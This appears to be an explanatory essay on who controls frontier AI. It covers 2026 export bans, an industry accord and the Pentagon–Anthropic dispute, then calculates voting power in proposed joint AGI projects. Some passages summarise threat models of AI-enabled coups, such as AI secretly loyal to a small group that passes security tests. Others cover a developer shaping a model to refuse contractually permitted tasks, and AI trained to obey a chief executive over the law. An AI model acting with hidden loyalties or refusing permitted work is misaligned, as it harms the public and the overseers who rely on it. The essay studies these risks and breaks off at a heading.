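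Even people close to the administration disagreed about how far the restrictions should go. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, which matched or beat Fable and GPT-5.6 on at least one test. Sacks, who had called Anthropic reckless a month earlier, now warned that America would lose the race "if we bog ourselves down".

### The September accord

On 29 September, Trump signed an agreement with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, the president of OpenAI, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns xAI. The agreement was titled "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", according to Duball in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*.

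The companies agreed to set up strong internal controls, have independent auditors check them, and have a committee of each board examine the auditors' reports. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, report that the signatories were already doing or had already promised some of this. None of the steps they describe gives the government a say over who can use a model.

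Trump called the accord "morally binding" and said that a committee of about ten people would oversee it. He also told reporters that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that self-policing deserved so much trust. The accord left open whether its steps could later become law.

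Fable 5 has been back on general sale since July, and its successor, Fable 5.2, followed in November. The government's system for reviewing models consists of an executive order, an unpublished framework and a set of promises. The Commerce Department still has the export powers it used in June.

### The Pentagon dispute over military use

A separate conflict, over what the military could do with Claude, began before Mythos. Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security work but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a later court opinion. In January, Pentagon chief Pete Hegseth ordered officials to write "any lawful use" into AI contracts. On 24 February he gave Amodei three days to accept such a term, and Anthropic refused on 26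 February.

Trump then told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's models. On 3 March, Hegseth formally determined that Claude was a supply chain risk, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer ordered its removal within 180 days. Defence contractors could not use it for government work either. But by May the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies bypass the designation and adopt Anthropic's newest models.

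Anthropic challenged the Pentagon in two courts because the government had relied on two different laws. The results so far are split:

- In August, a federal judge in California found that one designation was "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
- On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, under a 2018 law on the security of government purchases. The Pentagon can therefore go on removing Claude and barring it from defence work, as Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, reports.

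On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the second case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands, according to Law360's *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant the request because the court has reversed rulings in favour of the executive in three major cases since 2018.

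Anthropic and the Pentagon each kept part of the authority over how Claude was used. Anthropic could refuse to sell it for certain purposes and the Pentagon could refuse to buy it, so neither could force the other to accept its terms. But losing the military as a customer cost Anthropic money, and OpenAI had signed its own contract with the Pentagon by then.

The appeals court's reasoning also matters for shared projects. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design" so that it would not perform tasks the contract allowed. A customer with a contractual right to use a model for any lawful purpose can still depend on the people who train it. The same would be true of a government that had a vote on how a joint project's model was used but no staff helping to train it.

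### How quickly authority moved

Anthropic and OpenAI had the capability to build their own models throughout, but control over access changed several times:

| Period in 2026 | Model | Who decided on access | Who could use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| April to early June | Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Glasswing partners |
| 9 to 12 June | Fable 5 | Anthropic | The public |
| 12 to 26 June | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department | No customers |
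| From 26 June | Mythos 5 | The government, with Anthropic | Over 100 American organisations at first |
| 26 June to 8 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, at the government's request | About 20 customers |
| From 1 July | Fable 5 | Anthropic | The public |

The government took control of who could use Anthropic's models with a single letter, whereas building a competitor to Anthropic would have taken it years, if it could have done so at all. It helped that the company was in the United States and chose to comply.

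Competition between companies did little to protect users abroad, because the same government could give orders to all three leading developers. Within two weeks, it had influenced the launches of two of them.

### What does this mean for a joint project?

The June ban suggests that a government can act within hours when the developer is on its territory, while its allies have to ask for a meeting first.

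We can't infer from the ban whether a host state would break an agreement with its partners, because the United States had not promised Britain a say over Fable 5. A treaty would make such a ban illegal and might make it more harmful to the host, for example if other members supplied chips or staff that the project needed. The members could also spread the hardware over several countries, so that no single government could switch it all off.

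The stakes were also low compared with those of AGI. The controls lasted 18 days, and users abroad still had other good models. Members of a joint monopoly would have no rival frontier model to turn to, so they would lose far more if the host cut them off. The host would also have more to gain by doing so.

The episode does not support the case for a race either, because it happened during one, and the allies had no authority over any of the leading American builders. A joint project would at least give them formal authority, but the events of June 2026 do not show how much that would help against a determined host country.

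## How can a joint monopoly spread authority while concentrating capability?

In June 2026, allied governments could only ask Washington to restore access to Fable 5. In a joint monopoly, they would pool their money, chips and staff in the only project allowed to train frontier models, and would vote on at least some of its decisions.

The ban on outside training and the votes depend on each other. If members kept their own national labs, a government that lost a vote could have its lab do what the project had refused to do. The ban removes that option, so a vote on the project becomes a vote on frontier AI as a whole. How much authority the members really share depends heavily on the voting rules, including small details of their wording.

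### Membership and votes in "Intelsat for AGI"

The philosopher William MacAskill set out detailed rules for such a project in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He calls the plan "Intelsat for AGI", after the international organisation that built the first global satellite communications network. The plan counts a system as AGI only if it does its work more cheaply than human experts. MacAskill describes the plan as work in progress and expects many of the specifics to be wrong, but they are concrete enough to use in calculations.

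Five of the nine founding members are the "Five Eyes" countries, which already share intelligence: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to the supply of chips. Taiwan is not a founder, even though it is home to TSMC, because MacAskill hopes that leaving it out will make China more likely to take part. Taiwan and China could both join later as ordinary members.

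Members buy shares in the project, and votes follow the shares:

| Holder | Share of equity | Votes |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 52% | Yes |
| The other eight founders together | 15% | Yes |
| Countries "in good standing" | 10% | Unclear |
| Later buyers | 23% | Countries only, not companies |

A country is in good standing if it has agreed not to train frontier models, whether or not it joins the project. Half of the 10% of equity set aside for these countries is divided equally and half in proportion to population, so a country with 1% of the world's people would get less than 0.1% of the equity. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment get seats on the project's board, so nearly all countries outside the founding group would have to invest to get one.

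Most decisions need a simple majority of the votes. Major decisions need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the founders (six of the nine). Major decisions include what goals and rules developers train the models to follow, whether to deploy a model, and whether to release its weights.

Forethought's *The International AGI Project Series* (2026) explains that other countries get real influence over a few decisions while the United States can "call the shots day to day", which should make the project faster and easier for Washington to accept. The United States gets 52% for the same reason. A note in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* concedes that this under-represents most of humanity, but suggests it may be the best feasible arrangement if the United States would refuse anything less.

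Allies could pay part of the project's cost, supply skilled staff and promise it priority access to scarce chips in return for a share in major decisions. They could also threaten to withhold chipmaking equipment if the United States went ahead alone. MacAskill argues that these threats might not need to be very credible, because the plan would require so little of the United States.

### The Banzhaf index

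A member's share of the votes can be a poor guide to its power. Suppose three members have 50, 49 and 1 votes, and a proposal needs 51 to pass. The second member has 49 times as many votes as the third, but the two have equal power, because either can pass a proposal with the first member's support and they can't pass one without it, even together.

The Banzhaf index measures power by counting how often a member's switch from yes to no would change the result. To calculate it, list every group of members that could pass a proposal by voting yes. In each group, mark the members whose departure would make the proposal fail. These members are "decisive" in that group. In the example, three groups can win:

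- The first and second members have 99 votes. Both are decisive.
- The first and third have 51 votes. Both are decisive.
- All three have 100 votes. Only the first is decisive, because the proposal would still pass if either of the others left.

The first member is decisive three times and the other two once each, five times in all. Their shares of power are therefore 60%, 20% and 20%.

Petróczy (2025), in *Optimising the decision threshold in a weighted voting system*, gives the general formula. If η₁ is the number of groups in which member 1 is decisive, η₂ the number for member 2, and so on, then the power of member i is:

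βᵢ = ηᵢ / (η₁ + η₂ + … + ηₙ)

According to Felsenthal and Machover's *Voting Power Measurement* (2004), the statistician and geneticist Lionel Penrose published the basic idea in 1946, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf reinvented it in 1965. The method treats every pattern of yes and no votes as equally likely. Real governments do not vote at random, but Penrose argued that the assumption is more reasonable than it looks because nobody can easily predict how a representative will vote on future questions. The method is useful for comparing a project's rules before anyone knows what its members will disagree about.

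### Who would have the power in "Intelsat for AGI"?

On ordinary decisions, the United States has 52% of the votes and needs no one else, so its index is 100%. The other eight founders have 15% of the votes but no power. Luxembourg was in this position in a real organisation, the European Economic Community, where its vote in the Council of Ministers could never change a result before 1973 (Leech, 2002, *Voting power in the governance of the International Monetary Fund*).

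The United States cannot make major decisions alone. For simplicity, suppose that only the founders vote and that the other eight hold equal shares. Together the nine have 67 points of equity, so a two-thirds majority takes about 44.7. The United States has 52 points and the other eight have 15 combined, so the only effect of the two-thirds rule is to give the United States a veto. But the founders' rule requires six of the nine founders to agree, so the United States also needs five of the other eight.

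The United States is decisive in every group that can win. There are 56 ways to choose five partners out of eight, 28 ways to choose six, eight ways to choose seven and one way to choose all eight:

56 + 28 + 8 + 1 = 93

Britain, or any other founder, is decisive only when exactly four of the remaining seven partners have joined the United States, so that its own vote makes the fifth. There are 35 ways to choose those four. The nine founders are therefore decisive 93 + 8 × 35 = 373 times in all:

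- United States: 93 / 373 = 24.9%
- Each other founder: 35 / 373 = 9.4%

The Herfindahl-Hirschman index can compare these figures with the concentration of capability. A single project scores the maximum of 10,000 for capability, whatever its voting rules. Authority over ordinary decisions also scores 10,000, because one country makes them. For major decisions, the nine shares of power score about 1,330, equivalent to seven or eight equal holders. On these assumptions, a joint monopoly can spread authority over major decisions quite widely while capability remains fully concentrated.

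The 24.9% understates the power of the United States, though, because no major decision can pass without its support. The index can badly understate a veto, as it does at the International Monetary Fund (IMF). The United States has 16.49% of the votes on the IMF's Board of Governors, according to Petróczy. When a decision needs half the votes, its Banzhaf power is 23.26%. When a decision needs 85%, as some important ones do, that falls to 2.91%, the same as Japan's. Yet the United States can block such a decision alone, while Japan, with 6.14% of the votes, cannot.

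Leech separates the power to prevent action from the power to initiate it. In the nine-founder calculation, the United States is indispensable to all 93 winning groups, so it can always block a major decision. Each other founder is indispensable to 35 of the 93, or 38%. The United States has much less power to initiate action, because any four other founders can block its proposals. If the other founders held equal shares, those four would have only 7.5% of the equity.

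The British economist John Maynard Keynes raised the same problem in 1943, when Britain and the United States were designing the IMF. The American delegation wanted major decisions to require four-fifths of the votes so that the United States could block them. Keynes warned that the rule would also help groups of smaller countries block American proposals. Based on calculations that support Keynes, Leech recommends simple majorities for all decisions. That advice would not suit "Intelsat for AGI", where a simple majority rule would give the United States sole control.

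Shared authority also makes it harder to decide anything. Nine founders can vote yes or no in 512 patterns. A proposal passes in 256 of them under the ordinary rule, but in only 93 (18%) under the rule for major decisions. Whether that is good depends on what happens when a vote fails. If the founders cannot agree to deploy a model, it presumably stays undeployed, which is usually the cautious outcome, but the same deadlock can also leave a mistake uncorrected in the rules that a deployed model follows.

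### How small changes in wording move the power

The plain-English draft treaty at the end of MacAskill's proposal leaves out the founders' rule and requires only two-thirds of the votes for a major decision. If only the founders vote, the United States holds 52 of 67 points, or 77.6%, and can make every major decision alone. Dropping the founders' rule therefore raises the United States' index from 24.9% to 100%.

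It matters just as much whether the two-thirds refers to the founders' votes, as the calculations so far assumed, or to all the equity. If it refers to all the equity, a proposal needs 66.7 points. The founders have 67 points between them, so if only they take part, losing even one of the smaller founders would leave them short. All nine would have to agree, with or without the founders' rule.

| Type of decision | Two-thirds of what? | Who must agree | US power | Each other founder | Voting patterns that pass |
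|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Not applicable | The US alone | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Major, with the founders' rule | Founders' votes | The US and any five others | 24.9% | 9.4% | 18.2% |
| Major, without the founders' rule | Founders' votes | The US alone | 100% | 0% | 50% |
| Major, under either text | All equity | All nine | 11.1% | 11.1% | 0.2% |

In practice other countries would also vote, so the 23% of shares for sale matter. Companies can buy these shares but cannot vote them. If companies bought all 23 points and the project left them out of the vote count, the United States would hold 52 of the remaining 77 points, or 67.5%. That is just over two-thirds, which under the draft treaty would let it make every major decision alone.

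The proposal does not specify whether the project would count votes this way. Its summary gives the United States "52% of votes", which suggests a fixed share. It also makes votes proportional to equity but gives companies no votes, without explaining what happens to the votes their shares would have carried. If the total still included those votes, the United States would stay at 52% and would always need partners for a major decision.

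If companies' shares carried no votes, the United States would reach two-thirds only if companies held at least 22 of the 23 points, so a small purchase could decide the matter. If the 10% for countries in good standing also carried no votes, companies would need to hold only 12 points. Because the project would sell this equity in stages, the United States could start with more than two-thirds of the votes and lose that position as other countries bought in. The founders' rule would protect the other founders in all of these cases, since the United States would still need five of them.

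Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for giving the countries in such a coalition fixed voting power. A treaty could do this by stating each founder's share of the votes directly, so that a company's purchase could not change it. It also argues that the arrangement should be temporary. The draft treaty accordingly calls for a permanent settlement within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes first. But whoever dominates the votes until then will have a strong position in negotiating that settlement.

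### What counts as a major decision?

The voting rules protect the smaller members only on matters that the treaty classes as major. The draft's list covers the training rules, deployment, release of weights, which company builds the AI, who may own the technology, which countries the project may exclude, changes to the treaty, and enforcement. A separate clause requires two-thirds of the votes for the project's safety policy.

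Everything else is an ordinary decision. The draft does not specify who settles a dispute over whether a decision belongs on the list. If the board settles it by ordinary vote, the United States can rule that a decision is ordinary and then make it.

"When to deploy a model" is on the list, but the draft does not define deployment. If using a model in-house counts, for example to help build its successor, the full proposal requires six founders to approve it. If it does not count, the United States could authorise in-house use alone, and the other members might not vote on the model until it had done much of its work.

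Enforcement is harder to fix. It counts as a major decision, so it needs two-thirds of the votes, and the United States has more than a third however the project counts them. The other members therefore could not punish the United States for breaking the treaty unless it voted for the punishment. Many organisations avoid this problem by barring a member from voting in its own case, but the draft contains no such rule.

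### One project, but not quite one builder

The strength of the monopoly also depends on the wording of the proposal. In the summary of "Intelsat for AGI", members ban all frontier training outside the project. In the more detailed version, they stop training frontier models for AI research and development. The draft treaty is looser still, letting members train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP (arithmetic operations used in training) if the project approves and inspectors can verify that the model will not be able to automate much AI research.

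The list of major decisions doesn't include permitting training or changing the 10²⁷ threshold. Read literally, the draft would let the United States approve an American company's training run over the objections of every other member, though the inspections would still apply. Capability would then spread a little, but only to builders the United States favored.

The project would hire one or more companies to build the AI instead of employing the builders itself. MacAskill names Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind as examples. The project would own the models and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than the companies would otherwise attempt. Half of its computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The plan also includes kill switches and encrypted weights split among the founders to stop the host from taking over.

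Different parties would therefore hold different parts of the capability. The project would own the weights, but the company's staff would have much of the skill needed to produce the next model. If the company was American, the US government could also give it orders under American law, as the Commerce Department did to Anthropic in June. Choosing another company would be a major decision, so the founders could make it, but a company that had already built several generations of the project's models would be hard to replace.

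### What the voting calculations leave out

The index assumes that each founder votes independently, but countries with similar interests or close military ties may vote as a bloc. Under the full rule for major decisions, with only founders voting, the Five Eyes countries would have about 62% of the power combined if they voted separately. As a bloc they would have 79%, because they would need just one of the four chip countries to join them. Each chip country's power would fall from 9.4% to 5.3%.

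If the four chip countries formed a bloc instead, no major decision could pass without them. Their combined power would rise from 38% to 44%, equal to that of the United States. So if other democracies form a coalition before talks with Washington, as MacAskill suggests, it could also be useful after the project begins.

Members also bargain before they vote. At the IMF, formal votes are rare, and directors usually talk until they reach a consensus. Leech argues that voting strength still matters because the directors all know who would win a vote. But governments also have other sources of leverage. Japan and South Korea depend on the United States for their defence, while the Netherlands could block exports of ASML's machines. The same 9.4% could give much more influence to a government that can withhold something than to one that needs American protection.

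Perhaps the biggest omission in the draft treaty is members' access to information. A minister who votes on whether to deploy a model depends on tests run by the company or the project's staff. If those tests miss a danger, or nobody reports the danger to the minister, the vote provides little protection. The host is likely to know more than the other members because many of the staff and half of the computing power are on its territory. The other members could reduce this gap by placing their own experts inside the project, but the draft treaty gives them no right to do so.

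Finally, the index measures a member's influence over decisions, not its share of the project's profits. Felsenthal and Machover criticise researchers for confusing the two. Members do not divide a fixed amount of influence among themselves. For example, when a rule requires unanimity, all nine founders have equal shares of the power, but each has only a tiny chance of changing a result by voting yes.

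### MAGIC

An earlier proposal concentrates capability further but is much vaguer about authority. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) suggests a single international institution that would be the only one in the world allowed to develop advanced AI. Members would ban all other training above a computing limit, which the paper suggests setting at 10²⁴ FLOP. That would have been strict even in 2023, as Belfield, whose proposal appears below, estimates that GPT-4's training used twenty times as much.

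Cloud-computing companies would refuse to run anything larger, and members would control the sale of AI chips to non-member countries. The institution would work in one highly secure facility in a neutral country, perhaps Singapore, or in a network of fewer than ten labs. It would try to make models of existing strength safe before building stronger ones.

MAGIC would invite every country to join, and the United States and China might lead it together. Broad membership would give it a better claim to represent the world than a group of nine founders would have. But Hausenloy and colleagues do not say how members would vote, and they set aside whether governments would agree to such a ban. *Taking control* (2023), which also recommends MAGIC, promises "democratic oversight" and says development would go ahead once world leaders and AI experts have judged it safe. Much depends on which leaders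 those are and what happens when they disagree.

If MAGIC had about 190 members with one vote each, every state would have about 0.5% of the formal power. If five large countries each had a veto, those five would have much more power than the rest. Either arrangement would fit the description of MAGIC. Hausenloy and colleagues also expect that many countries would join the ban but that, for security reasons, few would take part in the most advanced research. Most members might then vote on work they could not inspect.

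### A partnership led by the United States

*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a partnership in which the United States, its democratic allies and leading technology companies share the costs of building frontier AI. The closest model is the programme that developed the F-35 fighter aircraft. The United States led that programme, while allies helped pay for it and received work and technology according to their contributions.

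The partnership would start with a pilot project and grow if it succeeded. It would not ban anyone else from training frontier models, but chipmakers would sell their best chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually to nobody else until a newer generation arrived. Private developers could join or use smaller models. Belfield acknowledges that this would concentrate capability further, "from perhaps four projects to perhaps one".

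The US government would probably make the decisions after consulting its allies, who would have no votes. Belfield considers rule by consensus, one vote per country, and votes weighted by contribution, as at the IMF, but thinks each could produce deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. With the only vote, the United States would have a Banzhaf index of 100% on every decision. It would have the same index on ordinary decisions in "Intelsat for AGI", so the two plans differ in formal authority only over the decisions that MacAskill classes as major.

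Belfield expects the allies to have influence anyway, because they could leave and take their money, chips and researchers with them. They would also learn about training runs as they happened, which would make it harder for one leader to do something reckless in secret. In principle, they could start a rival project with Dutch and East Asian chip technology, British and Canadian researchers, and cheap energy from Canada, France and Scandinavia.

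The allies' threat to leave is strongest at the beginning, when the United States still needs their help. Belfield doubts that a rival project would be fully credible even then, because the East Asian allies rely on American protection against China. Once the partnership had bought most of the best chips and trained several generations of models, departing allies would start far behind. A vote on major decisions would keep its formal force, so allies would have good reason to insist on one before they hand over their chips and researchers.

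## How does racing spread capability while concentrating authority within each project?

Belfield's allies could only threaten to start a rival project. In a race, rivals already exist, so a customer or engineer who dislikes how one builder behaves can go to another. But each builder makes its own decisions, and the pressure to win tends to leave fewer people making them.

### What keeps several builders going

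A race lasts as long as no builder gets far enough ahead to stop the others. Rivals can keep up partly because engineers take methods with them when they change jobs and large customers like to have a second supplier. Katzke and Futerman (2024) point out in *The Manhattan Trap* that a state can also close much of a gap at very little cost by stealing a rival's weights. They expect that if AI improves gradually, other states will keep up through their own projects before anyone can turn a lead into military dominance.

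Fear of losing also keeps builders in the race. Before Anthropic sold shares to the public, it had to publish a filing about its business, called an S-1. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the company's core plan as "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI. Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. On Mowshowitz's reading, it will slow down only as part of an industry-wide effort. A company that reasons this way will keep racing even if its leaders think the race is dangerous.

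### How rivals check one another

Other AI developers are among the few organisations that can tell whether a frontier model is dangerous, and they have a commercial reason to expose a competitor's failures. Researchers at Amazon, which develops its own models, found the jailbreak that led to the Fable 5 ban. Amazon also owns part of Anthropic, but its shares carry no votes except where the law requires them (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Amazon's research therefore had far more effect on Fable 5 than its shares could have. But outsiders can test only the models they can use, so they cannot check a model that a company keeps in-house.

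Rivals also hire each other's staff. Anthropic's founders came from OpenAI. An engineer who objects to a decision can threaten to leave and do similar work at a rival, which gives staff some bargaining power. But when objectors leave, the people who remain are more likely to agree with the leadership, so the project may become less cautious.

Rivals give customers an alternative, so a builder that charges too much or forbids harmless uses will lose business. The same pressure weakens restrictions that might be wise. When Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms on military use, the Pentagon could turn to OpenAI. Competition makes it hard for any one company to impose its rules on everyone, but it does not give outsiders a say in any company's decisions.

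### How authority narrows inside a project

Speed is one reason racing concentrates authority within a project. Suppose a company's board meets every three months. If AI made research ten times faster, 30 months of progress at today's pace would happen between meetings, and ten months' worth would happen during a 30-day government review. The directors could hold up the work and risk losing the race, or let the chief executive decide and hear about it afterwards.

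Secrecy further reduces the number of people who have a say in a project. A builder that fears spies will limit who can see its weights, methods and test results, which is reasonable because it cannot get stolen weights back. But the same limits also exclude employees who might object, outside experts and most legislators. Katzke and Futerman expect extreme security measures to centralise a project and perhaps deter talented researchers. They conclude that the winner of a race would have built its system quickly, in secret and without public input.

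The people who remain in the circle decide what the model is trained to do, including whose orders it follows and what it refuses. In an ordinary organisation, a leader's order passes through many employees who can question, soften or leak it, whereas a training decision goes straight into every copy of the model. Forethought expects that a privately built AGI would by default obey either the chief executive or the company's governing bodies. It thinks one-person rule is likely in the first case, and it still sees a major risk in the second because the chief executive could outwit the board or collude with it. It adds that companies' governance structures were neither designed nor tested for controlling political power.

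So far, even very powerful leaders have needed other people to carry out their orders. In August 1991, hardliners tried to take over the Soviet government, and their plot collapsed within three days, partly because elite troops refused to storm the Russian parliament building. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could remove this check, even in established democracies. They describe three ways in which it could help a small group, or one person, to seize power:

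- **Open loyalty to one leader.** A head of state or a general could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that person.
- **Secret loyalty.** The leaders of an AI project could train systems that pass security tests but have a hidden allegiance. An army that bought them would be arming the plotters.
- **Exclusive access.** A few senior people could have sole use of AI with superhuman skill at designing weapons, planning, persuading people and hacking, and could build up their power until they were able to take over.

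Racing makes some of these routes easier. People on a rushed project have less time to look for secret loyalties, and secrecy limits how many people can look. But a race between well-matched builders makes exclusive access harder to get, because several groups have similar systems. Davidson and colleagues recommend that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers, which is possible only if more than one exists.

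People's ability to check a leader by refusing to cooperate depends on how completely AI can replace them. A leader who has automated the ministries but needs human soldiers, or human technicians to keep the data centres running, can still be refused. Armies may also be slow to hand over control of weapons, in which case this check would weaken over years and legislatures and courts would have time to respond.

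### Who controls Anthropic?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026. The day before, the company had raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised by going public, according to *Fourteen to One* (Herbst, 2026). The investors who supplied that money received almost no authority in return.

They bought Class A shares, which have one vote each. Lichtenberg explains that Class A shares together can never carry more than 49.9% of the vote, however many exist. A single Class F share, held by a company that Anthropic's seven co-founders own, carries the other 50.1%. Anthropic warned buyers that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter" that goes to a shareholder vote. By the Banzhaf index, the founders' share has 100% of the power in these votes and the public has none. The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies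 for Mega-IPO* reported that Anthropic's leaders had never had extra voting power before, and described the aim of the change as protecting them from outside shareholder pressure.

The founders' authority does not depend on how much of the company they own. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own roughly 10% of the company. Each has pledged to give away 80% of their stake. They would then own about 2% together and still control 50.1% of the vote.

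Four of the seven founders can decide how to cast the Class F vote. If they have no majority, the share follows the split among Class A voters. A yes-or-no question always produces a majority while all seven take part. If one founder left, 20 of the 64 ways the remaining six could vote yes or no would be three-three ties, and the public's votes could then settle the matter. The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders for 90 days.

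A second special share, Class T, belongs to the Long-Term Benefit Trust. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the trust as an independent body of five members who have no financial interest in the company and can appoint and remove directors. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explained that this power would grow over time to cover a majority of the board, which it now does. In late October the trust had four members, including former Federal Reserve chair Ben Bernanke, and one empty seat.

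| Decision | Who makes it |
|---|---|
| Who fills a majority of the board's seats | The trust |
| Who fills the other seats | The founders, through the Class F share |
| Almost everything else that shareholders vote on | The founders, through the Class F share |
| Who joins the trust | The existing trustees |
| Who runs the company | The board |
| What Claude is trained to do and when to release it | The company's managers, who answer to the board |

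The last two rows describe how American companies usually work, so neither special share lets its holders directly decide the questions that matter most for decision authority. If the trustees disliked how Anthropic was training Claude, they could appoint directors who shared their view, and those directors could overrule or replace the chief executive, Dario Amodei. That would take time, and the trustees would first have to know about the problem.

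The trust's majority can also be weaker in practice than on paper. Shortly before the listing, the trust controlled four of the board's seven seats, according to *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026). One of the four was vacant, so the remaining six directors could split three against three, and Amodei, as chief executive, could break the tie. Until the trustees filled the vacancy, he could win a contested vote with the support of his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president, and the director elected by investors.

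The founders and employees may also be able to overrule the trust together, according to Mowshowitz's reading of the filing. The agreement that governs the trust was not public in October, so outsiders could not check the conditions. If a trustee wanted to halt a profitable model, the employees would not be neutral, because they would be risking a great deal of money. At the end of the first day's trading, about 5,300 founders and employees held shares worth $433 billion, according to a chart that Herbst reproduces. Excluding the founders' shares, the average was about $50 million per person.

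In October, 15 people (seven founders, four trustees and four other directors) held nearly all the formal authority inside Anthropic. The White House accord of September does little to widen that group. Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* that the accord names no public authority to receive the auditors' reports or impose penalties. Anthropic's auditors would report instead to directors chosen by the trust and the founders.

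This arrangement has a safety advantage because investors cannot force the founders to release a model early. The founders can therefore give up profits if they think a release is too dangerous, but nobody outside the group can make them do so. If enough founders leave, control passes to the trust, which Mowshowitz considers a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety.

### Meta, OpenAI and a government project

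Control is even more concentrated at Meta. Mark Zuckerberg has super-voting shares, as The Next Web's *Anthropic is preparing supervoting shares for its founders before the IPO* notes, and they give him a majority of the votes. Meta has no equivalent of Anthropic's trust, so a shareholder who disagreed with Zuckerberg about AI would have to persuade him or sell.

OpenAI shows how far effective authority can differ from formal authority. In November 2023 its non-profit board, which had full legal power to do so, dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees then threatened to leave for Microsoft, which had offered to hire them. Within five days Altman returned and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

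The staff won because OpenAI could not operate without them and because another company wanted to hire them. They defeated the board that was supposed to oversee the chief executive, so staff power doesn't always support oversight. But if AI did most of OpenAI's research, a similar threat to leave would be much less effective, whichever side the employees were on.

A government project would replace the board and the shareholders with a chain of command. The head of government would give orders to a minister or general, who would pass them to the project's director. Everyone in the chain could lose their job for refusing an order, and classification rules would stop most of them from explaining their objections in public. In a democracy, voters could remove the head of government, legislators could cut off the money, and courts could rule that an order is illegal. No company can offer these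 checks, and Forethought prefers a government-led project for reasons of this kind. But the checks work only if legislators and judges know what the project is doing.

Katzke and Futerman doubt that the checks would survive if the United States won a race to superintelligence, meaning AI that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all mental work. They start from an assumption made by supporters of such a race, that the first country to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage over every other state. But if a system could defeat China's armed forces, the few people who controlled it could also overpower opponents at home. A coup would become much easier, and liberal democracy, which the race was supposed to protect, would depend on the goodwill of those few people and might not survive.

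One possible answer is to train the AI to refuse unconstitutional orders, as a good soldier should. Katzke and Futerman take this idea seriously but think working out the right principles would require time and openness, which a race takes away.

They also deny that a race is inevitable. In their model, two states each choose whether to race or hold back. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 10. If both race, each gets 1. A state that races alone gets 2, and the one that held back gets 0. Suppose a state thinks the other will hold back with probability p:

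- Holding back is worth 10p on average.
- Racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p) = 1 + p.

Holding back is better whenever 10p is greater than 1 + p, or when p is above one in nine, so even slight trust is enough. But this result assumes that winning alone is worth only 2. If it were worth 9, a state would hold back only if it thought the other was more likely than not to do the same. A government that expects to control superintelligence safely might well choose a figure nearer 9, so the two sides of this debate disagree mainly about what the winner would get.

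### Could a company overpower its own government?

Cotra considers what would happen if a company, rather than a state, got far ahead. Software companies already need AI to find and fix flaws before attackers use AI to exploit them. Auditors may come to need it to detect fraud by AI, and armies to defend against other armies' AI. While several companies have similar models, a government can use one company's model to check another's. If one company pulled far ahead, nobody else's AI would be good enough to defend against its models. Cotra writes that we might then have to "rely entirely on Claude to protect ourselves from Claude".

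The company could sell its AI to the government. Cotra argues that if the company had trained the AI to obey its chief executive, the effect would be like having foreign double agents run the entire US government. The company could also keep the AI to itself and use it to develop weapons that threatened the US military.

The June ban is weak evidence against this, because the government did not depend on the two models that Anthropic switched off within hours of receiving a letter. If Claude had been running the police and the army's defences, switching it off would have left the country exposed, and officials might not have dared to send the letter. The danger is greatest if the government becomes dependent before it has a second supplier.

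Keeping several companies level would help, but Cotra thinks a closer race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. Cotra is more interested in two other rules. One would require companies to sell any model they use internally. The other would require them to train models to obey the law rather than the company, with controls to stop anyone from secretly changing this. An outside body would have to verify compliance with both. The first rule would also spread dangerous models more quickly, including those a company had kept in-house because it thought they were unsafe to sell.

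Linch, a reader of Cotra's article, thought the government was much more likely to partly or fully nationalise the AI companies. Officials in the executive branch could then control what the models are trained to do and when the companies release them. Nationalisation would keep a company from becoming too powerful for its government, but it would do so by giving the same power to the government's leaders.

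### How likely is control by a very small group?

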